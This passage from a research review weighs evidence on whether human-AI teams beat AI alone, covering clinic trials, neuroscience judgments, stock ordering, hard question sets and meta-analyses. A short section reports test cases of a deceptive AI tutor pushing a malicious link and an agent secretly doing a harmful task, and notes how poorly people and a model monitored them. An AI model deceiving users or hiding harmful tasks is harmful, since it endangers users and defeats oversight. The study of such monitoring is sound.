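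After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, so the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the difference was not statistically significant.

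A modest benefit remains possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same company's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), found that clinicians with a nearly identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if such errors caused every treatment failure, reductions of that size would be too small for the later trial to detect reliably. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, adds that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment (NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). Better decisions would make little difference to them.

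The officers' recorded decisions did improve. Family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing whether the officer had used AI. Officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and the same was true of treatment plans. But the reviewers judged the written record, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into it, so some of the improvement may have been only in the notes. The researchers also checked specific treatments, such as antibiotics for fever, in smaller groups of patients and found no clear difference.

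The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show whether the officers improved on the AI's advice. The closest evidence is an expert review of 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The experts considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases. Even if every alert that fell short of "mostly safe" led to an unjustified response, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to good advice. The officers had only 42 pieces of bad advice to catch. This again suggests that underreliance was the larger problem, at least for the most urgent warnings. But some of these decisions may have been more sensible than they looked, because the experts worked from the records, and an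 officer might have known that a patient had refused a treatment or couldn't afford it.

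## Neuroscience predictions, stock control and hard question sets

In several of the medical trials, the team did worse than the AI alone because doctors rejected good advice. A weaker human might still improve a stronger AI if a formula combined their answers, or if people could tell more easily from the work when the advice was wrong. Three studies outside medicine test this. In the first, a formula combined neuroscientists' judgments with those of language models; in the second, students ordered stock for a shop with advice from a language model; and in the third, members of the public answered questions from hard test sets. The AI did better than the people on average in all three, though only slightly in the first two.

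### Telling real neuroscience results from altered ones

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used 100 cases from a test called BrainBench. Each case gave the background and methods of a study published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, followed by two versions of its results. One was real, and GPT-4 had altered the other so that it still made sense but reported a different finding, such as an increase instead of a decrease. The judges had to pick the real one. The paper calls this forecasting, although the results already existed and the judges had only two options.

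The researchers recruited 171 neuroscience experts, who judged three cases each and provided 503 usable judgments. The AI judgments came from three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023.

The merging method starts with each judge's choice and confidence. Experts chose a version and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. For the models, the researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. They took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence.

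Each judgment then becomes a single number. Its size is the judge's confidence, and it is positive if the judge chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. A logistic regression gives each judge a weight (b) and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁ × expert's number + b₂ × model's number

probability that the first version is real = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The regression finds the weights that best predict the right answers in cases where those answers are known. Judges who are usually right, and more confident when they are right, get more weight. To test the method fairly, the researchers fitted the weights on 99 of the 100 cases and predicted the answer to the remaining one. They did this for each case in turn.

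Suppose, using invented figures, that b₀ is zero, the expert's weight is 0.02 and the model's is 0.5. The expert chooses the first version with a confidence of 80, and the model favours the second by a gap of 2. The score is 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, which means a 65% chance that the first version is real, so the expert's choice wins. If the expert's confidence had been 40, the score would have been −0.2 and the model's choice would have won.

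The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Adding one expert improved all seven possible combinations of the three models, including each model alone. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts, so the direction of the gain is clearer than its size. The seven improvements are also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because they all came from the same three models, 100 cases and group of experts.

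This is still better evidence of a human contribution than the merged groups in the skin cancer research, where several people joined one network. Here a single expert improved a team of three models. The experts also found different cases difficult, while the models tended to struggle with the same ones. But the models all came from one family, so a model from another developer might have added as much as the expert did.

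Yáñez and colleagues chose conditions in which merging human and model judgments was likely to work. They used cases altered by GPT-4 because the models' lead over the experts was larger on cases altered by neuroscientists. They also left out the models that scored highest on BrainBench, because a person can add less to a much stronger model. They expect the benefit to shrink as models improve. The study shows that an expert could improve the judgments of the Llama 2 models of 2023, but it would have to be repeated with current models to show whether experts still help.

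### Ordering stock

In the inventory experiment, a person made the final decision. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants in a classroom play a game in which they managed the stock of one clothing product at a time. In each period they saw the current stock, past demand and the orders on their way, then decided how many units to order. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid to store the leftovers if they ordered too much.

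The demand figures came from real sales of a swimwear item, a blazer and a pair of trousers. Swimwear orders arrived at once and blazer orders took one period. A quarter of the trouser orders never arrived, and players got no notice of which ones were lost.

Participants could get advice from two sources. The first was a standard optimization method, which estimates demand from past sales, sets a target for stock and orders enough to reach it, up to a limit. It assumes demand is steady and every order arrives as promised. The second was Gemini 3 Flash, a fast language model from Google. It received the optimization method's recommendation, the date and a description of the product, and could depart from that recommendation.

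The score is the profit divided by the maximum possible profit, which comes from meeting all demand and having no stock left over. Losses count as zero. Each participant used a different arrangement for each product, in random order, though some didn't finish all three.

| Who decided | Advice or guidance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization method | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Optimization method | 0.466 |
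| Language model | Optimization method | 0.482 |
| Language model | Optimization method, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Optimization method and language model | 0.534 |

To test for complementarity, Baek and colleagues compared the last arrangement with the better of two baselines, a person advised by the optimization method and a language model advised by it. Across the three products, the team averaged 0.534 and the better baseline 0.484, a gain of about 10% that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

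People helped only when they made the final decision themselves. When they gave the language model general instructions instead, the score was slightly lower than the model's score alone. The model may not have turned their instructions into the orders they had in mind, or four periods may have been too long to wait before correcting a mistake.

#### How strong the baselines were

The human baseline was fairly strong because those participants had advice from the optimization method. But they were not professional buyers, and they did not play for money or grades. Experienced buyers might have scored higher in both arrangements.

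The AI baseline is easier to criticise. Baek and colleagues also tested the systems without people on 1,320 sets of demand data. When deliveries were reliable, the systems did better if the language model forecast demand and the optimization method calculated the order. On real products, this arrangement scored 0.537, compared with 0.525 when the language model chose the order. Deliveries were reliable for two of the three products in the classroom, but the researchers didn't try this arrangement on them.

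A simple program could also have fixed the problem with the third product. The optimization method counted lost orders as stock on its way and therefore ordered too little. The language model had instructions to look for lost orders, but it sometimes missed them and followed the method's low recommendation. Participants ordered more than the model suggested. In this game, late orders never arrived, so a program could have written off every overdue order without a language model or a person.

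The gain also varied by product. Baek and colleagues ran a stricter test that allows for the possibility that strong players ignored the AI and weak ones copied it, in which case nobody would have done better than both alternatives. By this measure, the team's advantage was clearly above zero only for the swimwear, at 0.048 (interval 0.004 to 0.091). It was −0.012 for the blazer (−0.037 to 0.009) and 0.022 for the trousers (−0.034 to 0.074).

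They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, scored higher with the AI than either they or the AI would have scored alone. Nobody played the same product twice, so this estimate compares groups. If 70% of the baseline scores are at or below some level, and only 40% of the team scores are, then at least 30% of people must have risen above that level. But the language model's results vary from run to run, and the estimate uses their average. A participant who accepted every recommendation would beat that average about half the time, so some of the people who appear to have improved on the AI may just have had a better-than-average run.

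The experiment is therefore good evidence that people improved on this system, but weaker evidence that they would improve on the best one available.

### Hard questions from nine sources

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their questions covered scientific knowledge, looking up facts, understanding long texts, logic puzzles and judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They excluded one of the nine question sources because the AI got 98.3% of that source's questions right, which left 1,586 questions.

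GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They also collected at least three human answers to each question from a pool of 420 people who had experience checking AI output but no particular expertise in the subjects. Participants could search the internet and use other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on them entirely, so the "human alone" answers may have involved some AI help.

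The researchers used 634 questions to learn how often answers at each confidence level were right. They then tested several rules on the other 952. The simplest rule used the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off, and otherwise used the human's. Unlike the neuroscience method, these rules choose either the AI's answer or the human's.

People alone got 49.9% right, the AI alone 68.9%, and the best rules for combining the two 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone is four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from luck. Jain and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a larger gain in fact-checking, where people scored 80.6%, the AI 87.7% and the combination 89.3%. People were much closer to the AI in that study.

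#### Why the rules gained so little

One reason is that people got few questions right that the AI got wrong. These made up 8.9% of the questions, or about 29% of the AI's errors. A rule that always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have scored about 78%, so the best rules achieved roughly a twentieth of the possible gain. No real rule could reach 78%, because the questions were multiple-choice and some of the people's right answers must have been lucky guesses.

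The other reason is that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to when people would do better. According to the paper's abstract, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The results in an appendix are more mixed. On 191 questions chosen because the AI was unsure, it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 81% of the time. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

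People also struggled with the questions the AI was unsure about. On the 122 such questions in the test set, individual people were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Giving people all of these questions would have made the results worse.

#### Showing people two answers

Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each.

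| | All 122 questions | 46 the AI got right | 76 the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

The assisted people and the AI effectively tied, as the difference of 0.6 points is about two answers out of 366. People rejected 39% of the AI's right answers. That would greatly reduce accuracy if the AI were good, but the override condition implies that an AI that is wrong most of the time is easy to match.

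About two-thirds of the extra right answers came on questions that the AI had got right, where the gain was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Xu and colleagues see this as overreliance, because when the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. In the medical trials, doctors more often rejected good advice. People's accuracy also rose by 5.3 points on the questions that the AI got wrong, though that could be chance. The suggestions sometimes misled people and sometimes included a near miss that they could correct. People also tended to favour the first suggestion and overlook the second, even when the second was right.

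### Signs that the AI is wrong

None of the three studies shows that people often know when an AI is wrong, but the studies differ in what clues to its errors were available. In the neuroscience cases, both the experts and the models were more accurate when they were more confident, so a formula could use the confidence of both. Yáñez and colleagues don't report how often the experts were right when the models were wrong.

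Stock control has no single right answer, but the player sees what happens after each order, unlike a doctor who gives one answer to a written case. An overdue delivery or a sudden jump in demand is a sign that the AI's assumptions no longer hold, and the player sees it in time to change the next order. Baek and colleagues found that participants departed furthest from the AI's advice at such moments. Participants also ordered fewer blazers than the AI suggested in summer and more as autumn approached.

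For the mixed questions, the type of question may be a better guide than confidence to whether the person or the AI is right. All 12 fact-finding questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one fact, such as the title of an actor's oldest film. The AI did better when a question required several facts in sequence. In one set of conversations with a deceptive AI tutor, people noticed attempts to manipulate the user socially, while the AI detected technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing questions by type, but they found these patterns after seeing the answers, and some of the patterns rest on very few questions. A routing rule based on them would need testing on new questions.

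Frequent disagreement can also be weak evidence that people and AI would complement each other. In another set, people and an AI judged whether an AI agent was secretly carrying out a harmful task. They disagreed on 60% of the cases, which Xu and colleagues consider a great opportunity for complementarity. But people were right on only 42% of these yes-or-no questions, and the AI on 58%. Someone who tossed a coin would disagree with the AI half the time and correct half of its errors. Someone who always answered "suspicious" would have been right about two-thirds of the time, more often than the people or the AI.

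People also can't correct a mistake they aren't shown. In another experiment, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller tasks, gave a person the ones it was unsure about and combined the results into a final answer. This helped with fact-finding, where it got 11 of 20 low-confidence questions right, compared with 9 for people without help and 6 for the AI alone. But it got all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour wrong. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the case into ten tasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

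## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases cover very different work, but the results seem to depend less on the field than on how the person's and the AI's answers were combined. In the table, "level" means the gap between the AI and the team was small enough to be due to chance.

| Task | Who or what gave the final answer | AI alone scored? | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle chess, 2005–08 | Person, after consulting engines | Yes | Team, by a modest margin |
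| Skin lesions, single readers | Person, after seeing the AI's probabilities | Yes | AI and team level |
| Skin lesions, groups of readers | Formula | Yes | Team |
| Chest X-rays | Person, after seeing the AI's probabilities | Yes | AI, ahead of most radiologists |
| Mammograms, MASAI trial | Radiologists, with the AI setting how many read each image | No | Team, compared with two radiologists |
| Mammograms, German screening data | Routing by the AI's score | Yes | Team |
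| Diagnosis from written cases, four trials | Person, with AI advice | Yes | AI, in one trial by a margin that could be chance |
| Treatment plans with GPT-4 | Person, with AI advice | Yes | AI and team level |
| Treatment plans with GPT-5.4 | Person, with AI advice | Yes | AI |
| Clinic visits in Nairobi | Person, with AI alerts | No | No clear difference with or without AI |
| Neuroscience results | Formula | Yes | Team |
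| Stock control | Person, with AI advice | Yes | Team |
| Hard question sets | Rule based on the AI's confidence | Yes | AI and team level |

In seven of these rows, a person made the final decision and the researchers also scored the AI alone. The team beat the AI in only two of them, chess and stock control. In the four rows where a formula or rule produced the final answer, the team beat the AI in three and matched it in the other. The same contrast appears in the chest X-ray experiment, where a formula would have combined the two sets of probabilities better than the radiologists did.

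These cases are not a representative sample of the research, and the two groups of rows differ in other ways. Researchers mostly calculated the formula results from answers people had already given, so nobody had to work under the formula, and they could often fit it to data on both the people and the AI. In chess and stock control, people could also try out a move or see how one order had turned out before making the next choice, which they couldn't do with written cases.

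### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews a much larger set of studies, which gives a better idea of how typical these results are. The review began with 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023, of which only 74 met its conditions. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested several displays or measures of success.

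To compare a test of bird photographs with a test of house prices, the researchers converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = c × (team's average score − comparison score) / S

S is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and c is a correction that matters only in small samples. Suppose people average 70% alone, the AI scores 80%, the team scores 78% and the standard deviation is 10 points. Ignoring the correction, g is +0.8 against the human alone and −0.2 against the AI, the better of the two.

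The average values of g given at the start were +0.64 against the human alone (interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 against the better party (−0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, these would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3. In a task with half that standard deviation, the same values of g would mean half as many points.

The average loss does not depend on any single experiment, since leaving out one at a time kept it between −0.28 and −0.19. The average gain over humans is less certain, because the smaller, less precise studies tended to report larger gains, as would happen if researchers and journals favoured positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias when comparing teams with the better of the human and the AI alone. But the method may slightly exaggerate the loss in that comparison. If a person and an AI are equally good, whichever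 happens to do better in the experiment becomes the benchmark, so the team is compared with a score raised by luck.

An estimated 97.7% of the variation in how teams did against the better of the human or AI alone reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than sampling error. So the useful question is what distinguishes the teams that did far better than average from those that did far worse.

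### The stronger partner

The results differed most clearly by whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. The team beat the humans by an average of 0.46 (interval 0.28 to 0.66) when the humans were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be part of the reason for the split, but it could appear even if judgment were the same in both groups, because the two kinds of team must meet different conditions to beat their stronger member. As explained at the start, a team with the stronger AI beats it only if the person is usually right when refusing to switch. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the person is more accurate, the team beats the person only if the person's switches to the AI's answer are right more often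 than wrong.

In all seven clinical studies analysed, switching to the AI's answer was right more often than wrong. Refusing to switch was right more often than wrong in only three, the same three in which the team beat the AI. People seem to find it easier to know when to accept the AI's suggestion than when to reject it, and a team depends on knowing when to reject it only if the AI is stronger than the person.

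Two of the seven studies can be compared unusually closely because they belonged to the same endoscopy project and used simulated AIs of similar accuracy (81% and 80%). Clinicians looking for small-bowel inflammation adopted right advice in 34% of the cases where they had started wrong, and kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 85% of cases. For clinicians assessing ulcerative colitis, the figures were 34% and 78%. The first group handled advice at least as well by these measures, yet it scored slightly below its AI, while the second group scored above its own. The second group had been more accurate to begin with (83% against 78%), so it had more right answers to keep.

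This pattern comes from comparing different tasks, and none of these studies randomly gave the same people a weaker or stronger AI. The experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs varied the task. The chess simulation did vary the gap in strength between partners, but it used a program in place of the person. The pattern also has exceptions. The centaur players, the stock players and the neuroscientists were all weaker than their AI partners, yet their teams did better than the AI alone.

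### Deciding and creating

The type of task also mattered. Teams fell 0.27 short of the better party when people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis experiments, but were 0.19 ahead when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. With only 34 comparisons, the gain on open-ended tasks could be due to chance (interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

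Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that AI does well. A person writing a report can supply the main idea and let the AI fill in the standard passages. The writer can also rewrite a paragraph they distrust and keep the rest of the draft, whereas a doctor who distrusts an AI's diagnosis has to accept or reject the whole answer.

A hospital study from 2026 fits this explanation. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. The estimated share of ratings that were 4 or higher was 85.4% for AI drafts revised by physicians, 64.6% for explanations by physicians alone and 53.3% for those by AI alone. The study took place at one centre and measured how good the explanations seemed to professionals,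 not how families understood them.

Teams do not always gain on open-ended work, however. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared written analyses of five cases. The AI alone averaged 33.8 points, physicians with AI 33.6 and physicians alone 29.0. The physicians added nothing measurable to the AI, although five cases is a very small sample. The 2026 review of generative AI described earlier also found that teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. It covered both decisions and creative work, so it doesn't contradict the difference between the two, but it shows that newer, more fluent AI has not turned the average loss into a gain.

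### When the AI's answer appears

Reviews limited to medicine reach a similar overall result. Peng Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity (abstract reproduced in Fitton, 2025, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone in studies that scored both.

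Individual papers may give a more favorable impression of human-AI teams. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, most of which reported benefits from such teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of results for patients. The number of studies reporting benefits is therefore weak evidence of how many teams beat the AI.

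Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians benefited more from the AI's advice when they saw it together with the case than when they had to make an initial judgment first. Junior clinicians also benefited more than senior ones, as in the skin cancer studies.

One plausible reason for the effect of timing is that people defend an answer once they have committed to it, as the knee radiologists seemed to do. But Campagner and colleagues suggest making people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that they stay engaged and can still catch its errors.

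The two recommendations partly serve different goals. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, a display that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores towards the AI's. This helps a clinic that will keep a person in charge anyway, but following the AI can't make the team more accurate than the AI. To do better, the person has to have a different answer and know when to stick with it. An initial judgment at least gives the person a separate answer to consider, and all three successful teams in the seven clinical studies began with one.

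There is little direct evidence on timing. The difference Liu and colleagues found comes from comparing studies that also varied in tasks, clinicians and AI systems. The one trial described earlier that tested both orders was inconclusive.

### Whether people need feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 review again and argue, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, that the average loss reflects how the experiments were designed more than how well people can work with AI. In the typical study, participants attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without learning the right answers. They had little chance to discover where the AI was reliable or how good they were themselves.

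Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case in at least some conditions. Teams in those conditions averaged 0.12 above the better party, and the rest averaged 0.17 below it, but the interval around each figure includes zero. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36 for the difference, which is weak evidence that feedback matters. It would raise a reader's confidence that feedback matters from 50% to about 70%.

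The result is stronger for studies in which the AI also explained its answers.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with AI explanations | 24 | 148 |
| Team against the better party | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Here the Bayes factor for feedback was 21. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. This makes sense, because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and someone who never sees the outcome can't learn which explanations to distrust.

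The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger than the evidence that teams with feedback beat the better of the human or AI alone, because the interval for the feedback group includes zero. The figures also rest on 24 comparisons from at most ten studies. In the other 74 comparisons with feedback, which had no explanations, Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback helped, but the evidence was too weak to rule out a benefit.

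The bigger problem is that none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers can easily give feedback when the right answer is clear and immediately available, and such tasks may suit human-AI teams for other reasons. To check this, Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each characteristic from the 2024 review added alongside feedback, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. But ten studies are too few to separate the effects of several overlapping differences.

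The published paper states that its results are correlational. An earlier version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2026), claimed that explanations increase synergy "only" when people get feedback. The evidence supports the wording of the final version, which says "mainly" and no longer calls learning crucial in its title.

What people learn from feedback also matters. In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants followed a better-performing AI more closely over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from. That would reduce the loss from rejecting good advice. But to beat the AI, people would have to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong, and an AI that makes few errors gives them few examples to learn from.

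In many workplaces, people also get incomplete feedback. A radiologist who recalls a woman for a biopsy can usually find out whether she had cancer. If the radiologist and the AI both clear her, the only feedback may be a cancer diagnosed a year or two later, possibly at another hospital. Radiologists can therefore learn much more easily from the AI's false alarms than from the cancers it misses.

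### How sensible physicians lose to the AI

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) shows in detail how a team can lose accuracy even when its members use advice fairly sensibly. The researchers built CORA, a system that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it used. Its answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

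The 46 physicians worked in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question themselves, then saw CORA's answer and citations, marked whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

Chanda and colleagues note that the assisted physicians were no more accurate than CORA alone. By their counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about 5 percentage points above the assisted physicians.

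| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 736 | 608 |

When physicians had started wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time (110 of 171). When they had started right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (31 of 48). They were far from blindly trusting Cora or stubbornly ignoring it, but they chose wrongly in about a third of the cases of each kind. Because the first situation came up more than three times as often as the second, the team lost 61 right answers through underreliance and 17 through overreliance.

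The physicians made 31 useful overrides and 67 harmful ones (the 61, plus 6 cases in which the physician and CORA had both been right and the physician changed to a wrong answer). They corrected 34% of CORA's errors and spoiled 10% of its right answers, a ratio of just over 3. To meet the override condition, they needed a ratio above 7, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If everything else had stayed the same, they would have had to adopt CORA's right answers more than 85% of the time to beat it.

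This arithmetic also helps explain why underreliance did more harm than overreliance in many of the medical studies. When an AI is usually right, people have many chances to reject good advice and few to accept bad advice, so underreliance can do more harm even if people are equally prone to both mistakes. In the hard question sets, however, people saw suggestions mostly on questions the AI got wrong, so the main danger was accepting a wrong suggestion.

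Groups also differ in their attitudes to AI advice. The kidney specialists and other doctors who used GPT-5 adopted right advice less than half the time and almost never followed wrong advice, so they really were reluctant to change their minds. Overreliance can still do serious harm when the AI fails. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which physicians trained in AI became less accurate when given deliberately flawed suggestions.

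#### What the citations did

The physicians' use of CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported it.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When advice appeared to be supported, people accepted good advice more often and resisted bad advice much less often. Chanda and colleagues consider this a safety risk, because a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look proven even when the passage lacks the evidence to settle the question.

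Still, it was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one passage supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Even a signal this informative will sometimes lead to a wrong answer, but the physicians did worse than CORA in both rows of the table. When they saw no support and kept their own answer, they were right in 23 cases and wrong in 33. They treated a lack of support as a sign that CORA was probably wrong, when it only meant that CORA was less reliable than usual.

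The study can't show that the citations caused these differences. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read them more generously. The lower resistance to wrong advice is also based on only 48 decisions. Some causal effect is more plausible given a separate experiment that Chanda and colleagues cite, in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were picked at random. But those participants were not experts, and they reported their trust instead of making medical decisions.

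Every physician looked at each question twice, and no comparison group did so without AI, so the second look may account for some of the improvement of almost 12 points. The questions came from public exam collections, which the model may have seen in training, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient. CORA's lead over the physicians might be smaller on unfamiliar cases.

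### Which conditions have experimental support

Experiments have tested some of the conditions that separate gains from losses by varying them directly, but the evidence for others comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways at once.

| Condition | Apparent effect on the team's result against AI alone | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person has information that the AI lacks | Improves it | Experiment with house prices and photographs |
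| The AI gives explanations or shows its confidence | Little or no net effect | Experiments on particular displays, and comparison between studies |
| A formula or routing rule gives the final answer | Often improves it | Mostly calculations from past answers to the same cases |
| The AI is more accurate than the person | Worsens it | Comparison between studies, and a simulation with chess programs |
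| The work is open-ended | May improve it | Comparison between studies |
| People see the AI's answer with the case | May bring the team closer to the AI | Comparison between studies, and one inconclusive trial |
| People learn the right answer after each case | May improve it, especially with explanations | Comparison between studies |

Private information has the most direct support and is the easiest to explain, but it helps only if it changes the answer. The patient's history, for example, made radiologists only slightly better at reading chest X-rays.

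The accuracy of the AI relative to the person has the largest measured effect, but researchers have rarely varied it deliberately. They could give the same clinicians versions of an AI with different error rates, randomly assigned across comparable cases. If the clinicians corrected errors and accepted right answers at the same rates with every version, the loss with the strongest AI would arise only because it left them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. If they became worse at spotting errors as the AI improved, that would be evidence for the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe. In the same experiment, researchers could tell a random half of the clinicians the right answer after each case, to test whether feedback teaches people to catch the AI's mistakes or only to agree with it more often.

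## How fast the human contribution shrinks

If researchers repeated such an experiment with each new generation of AI, they could also measure how long people stay useful after an AI overtakes them. That period starts when the AI alone becomes more accurate than unaided experts and ends when experts working with the AI stop beating the AI alone. During it, a weaker human still improves a stronger machine, as the freestyle chess players seem to have done. To measure it properly, researchers would need to score experts, AI and teams on comparable cases every year or so, using people who had time to get used to each system. No field appears to have such a series of measurements.

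### What decides how long a team leads

The override condition gives a rough idea of what the length depends on. With r as the share of the AI's errors that a person corrects and s as the share of its right answers that they spoil, the team stops beating the AI when the AI's accuracy reaches:

A* = r / (r + s)

The team's lead over an AI that is more accurate than the experts lasts as long as the AI takes to improve from the experts' accuracy to A*. If A* is no higher than the experts' accuracy, the team never leads such an AI.

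The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show that the time before human review stops helping an improving AI can vary widely. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors but changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. That puts A*, the AI accuracy above which their review stops helping, at about 77%, compared with their own accuracy of 76%. Endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions corrected 42% of errors and changed about 5% of right answers to wrong ones, so their A* was just under 90%, compared with their own accuracy of 77%. If an AI in each field matched the clinicians' accuracy and then gained five percentage points a year, the radiologists' review would stop helping within about two months, while the endoscopists' would help for more than two years.

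These figures assume that r and s stay the same as the AI improves. If they change, the lead could end sooner or last longer.

### The dates that exist

The years below are publication years, except for chess, where they are the years of the games. Cells are empty where there is no good evidence.

| Task | AI alone level with or ahead of unaided experts | Latest evidence of a team ahead of AI alone | First evidence of AI alone ahead of a team |
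|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 to 2005 | 2014, by a small and uncertain margin | |
| Skin lesions | 2019 | 2020, for groups of readers merged with the AI by formula | |
| Chest X-rays | 2023, on some findings | 2023, for a calculated merger | 2023, for most radiologists who saw the AI's predictions |
| Mammograms | 2023, before the consensus meeting | 2022, for routing | |
| Diagnosis from written cases | 2024 | | 2024 |

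Even in chess, the measured time over which the human contribution shrank depends on which events mark the start and end. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) dates the last win by an unaided human over an unaided computer to 2005. The period is three years if counted from that win to the last freestyle final in 2008, and 17 years if counted from Deep Blue's match in 1997 to the centaurs' small lead in 2014.

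In imaging, how long a human-AI team stays ahead of AI alone depends on whether a radiologist or a formula makes the final decision. In one chest X-ray experiment, most radiologists who saw the AI's predictions probably did not beat the AI, but a formula that merged the radiologists' and the AI's separate answers would have. A hospital that lets radiologists overrule the AI could therefore lose the team's lead years before one that uses such a formula.

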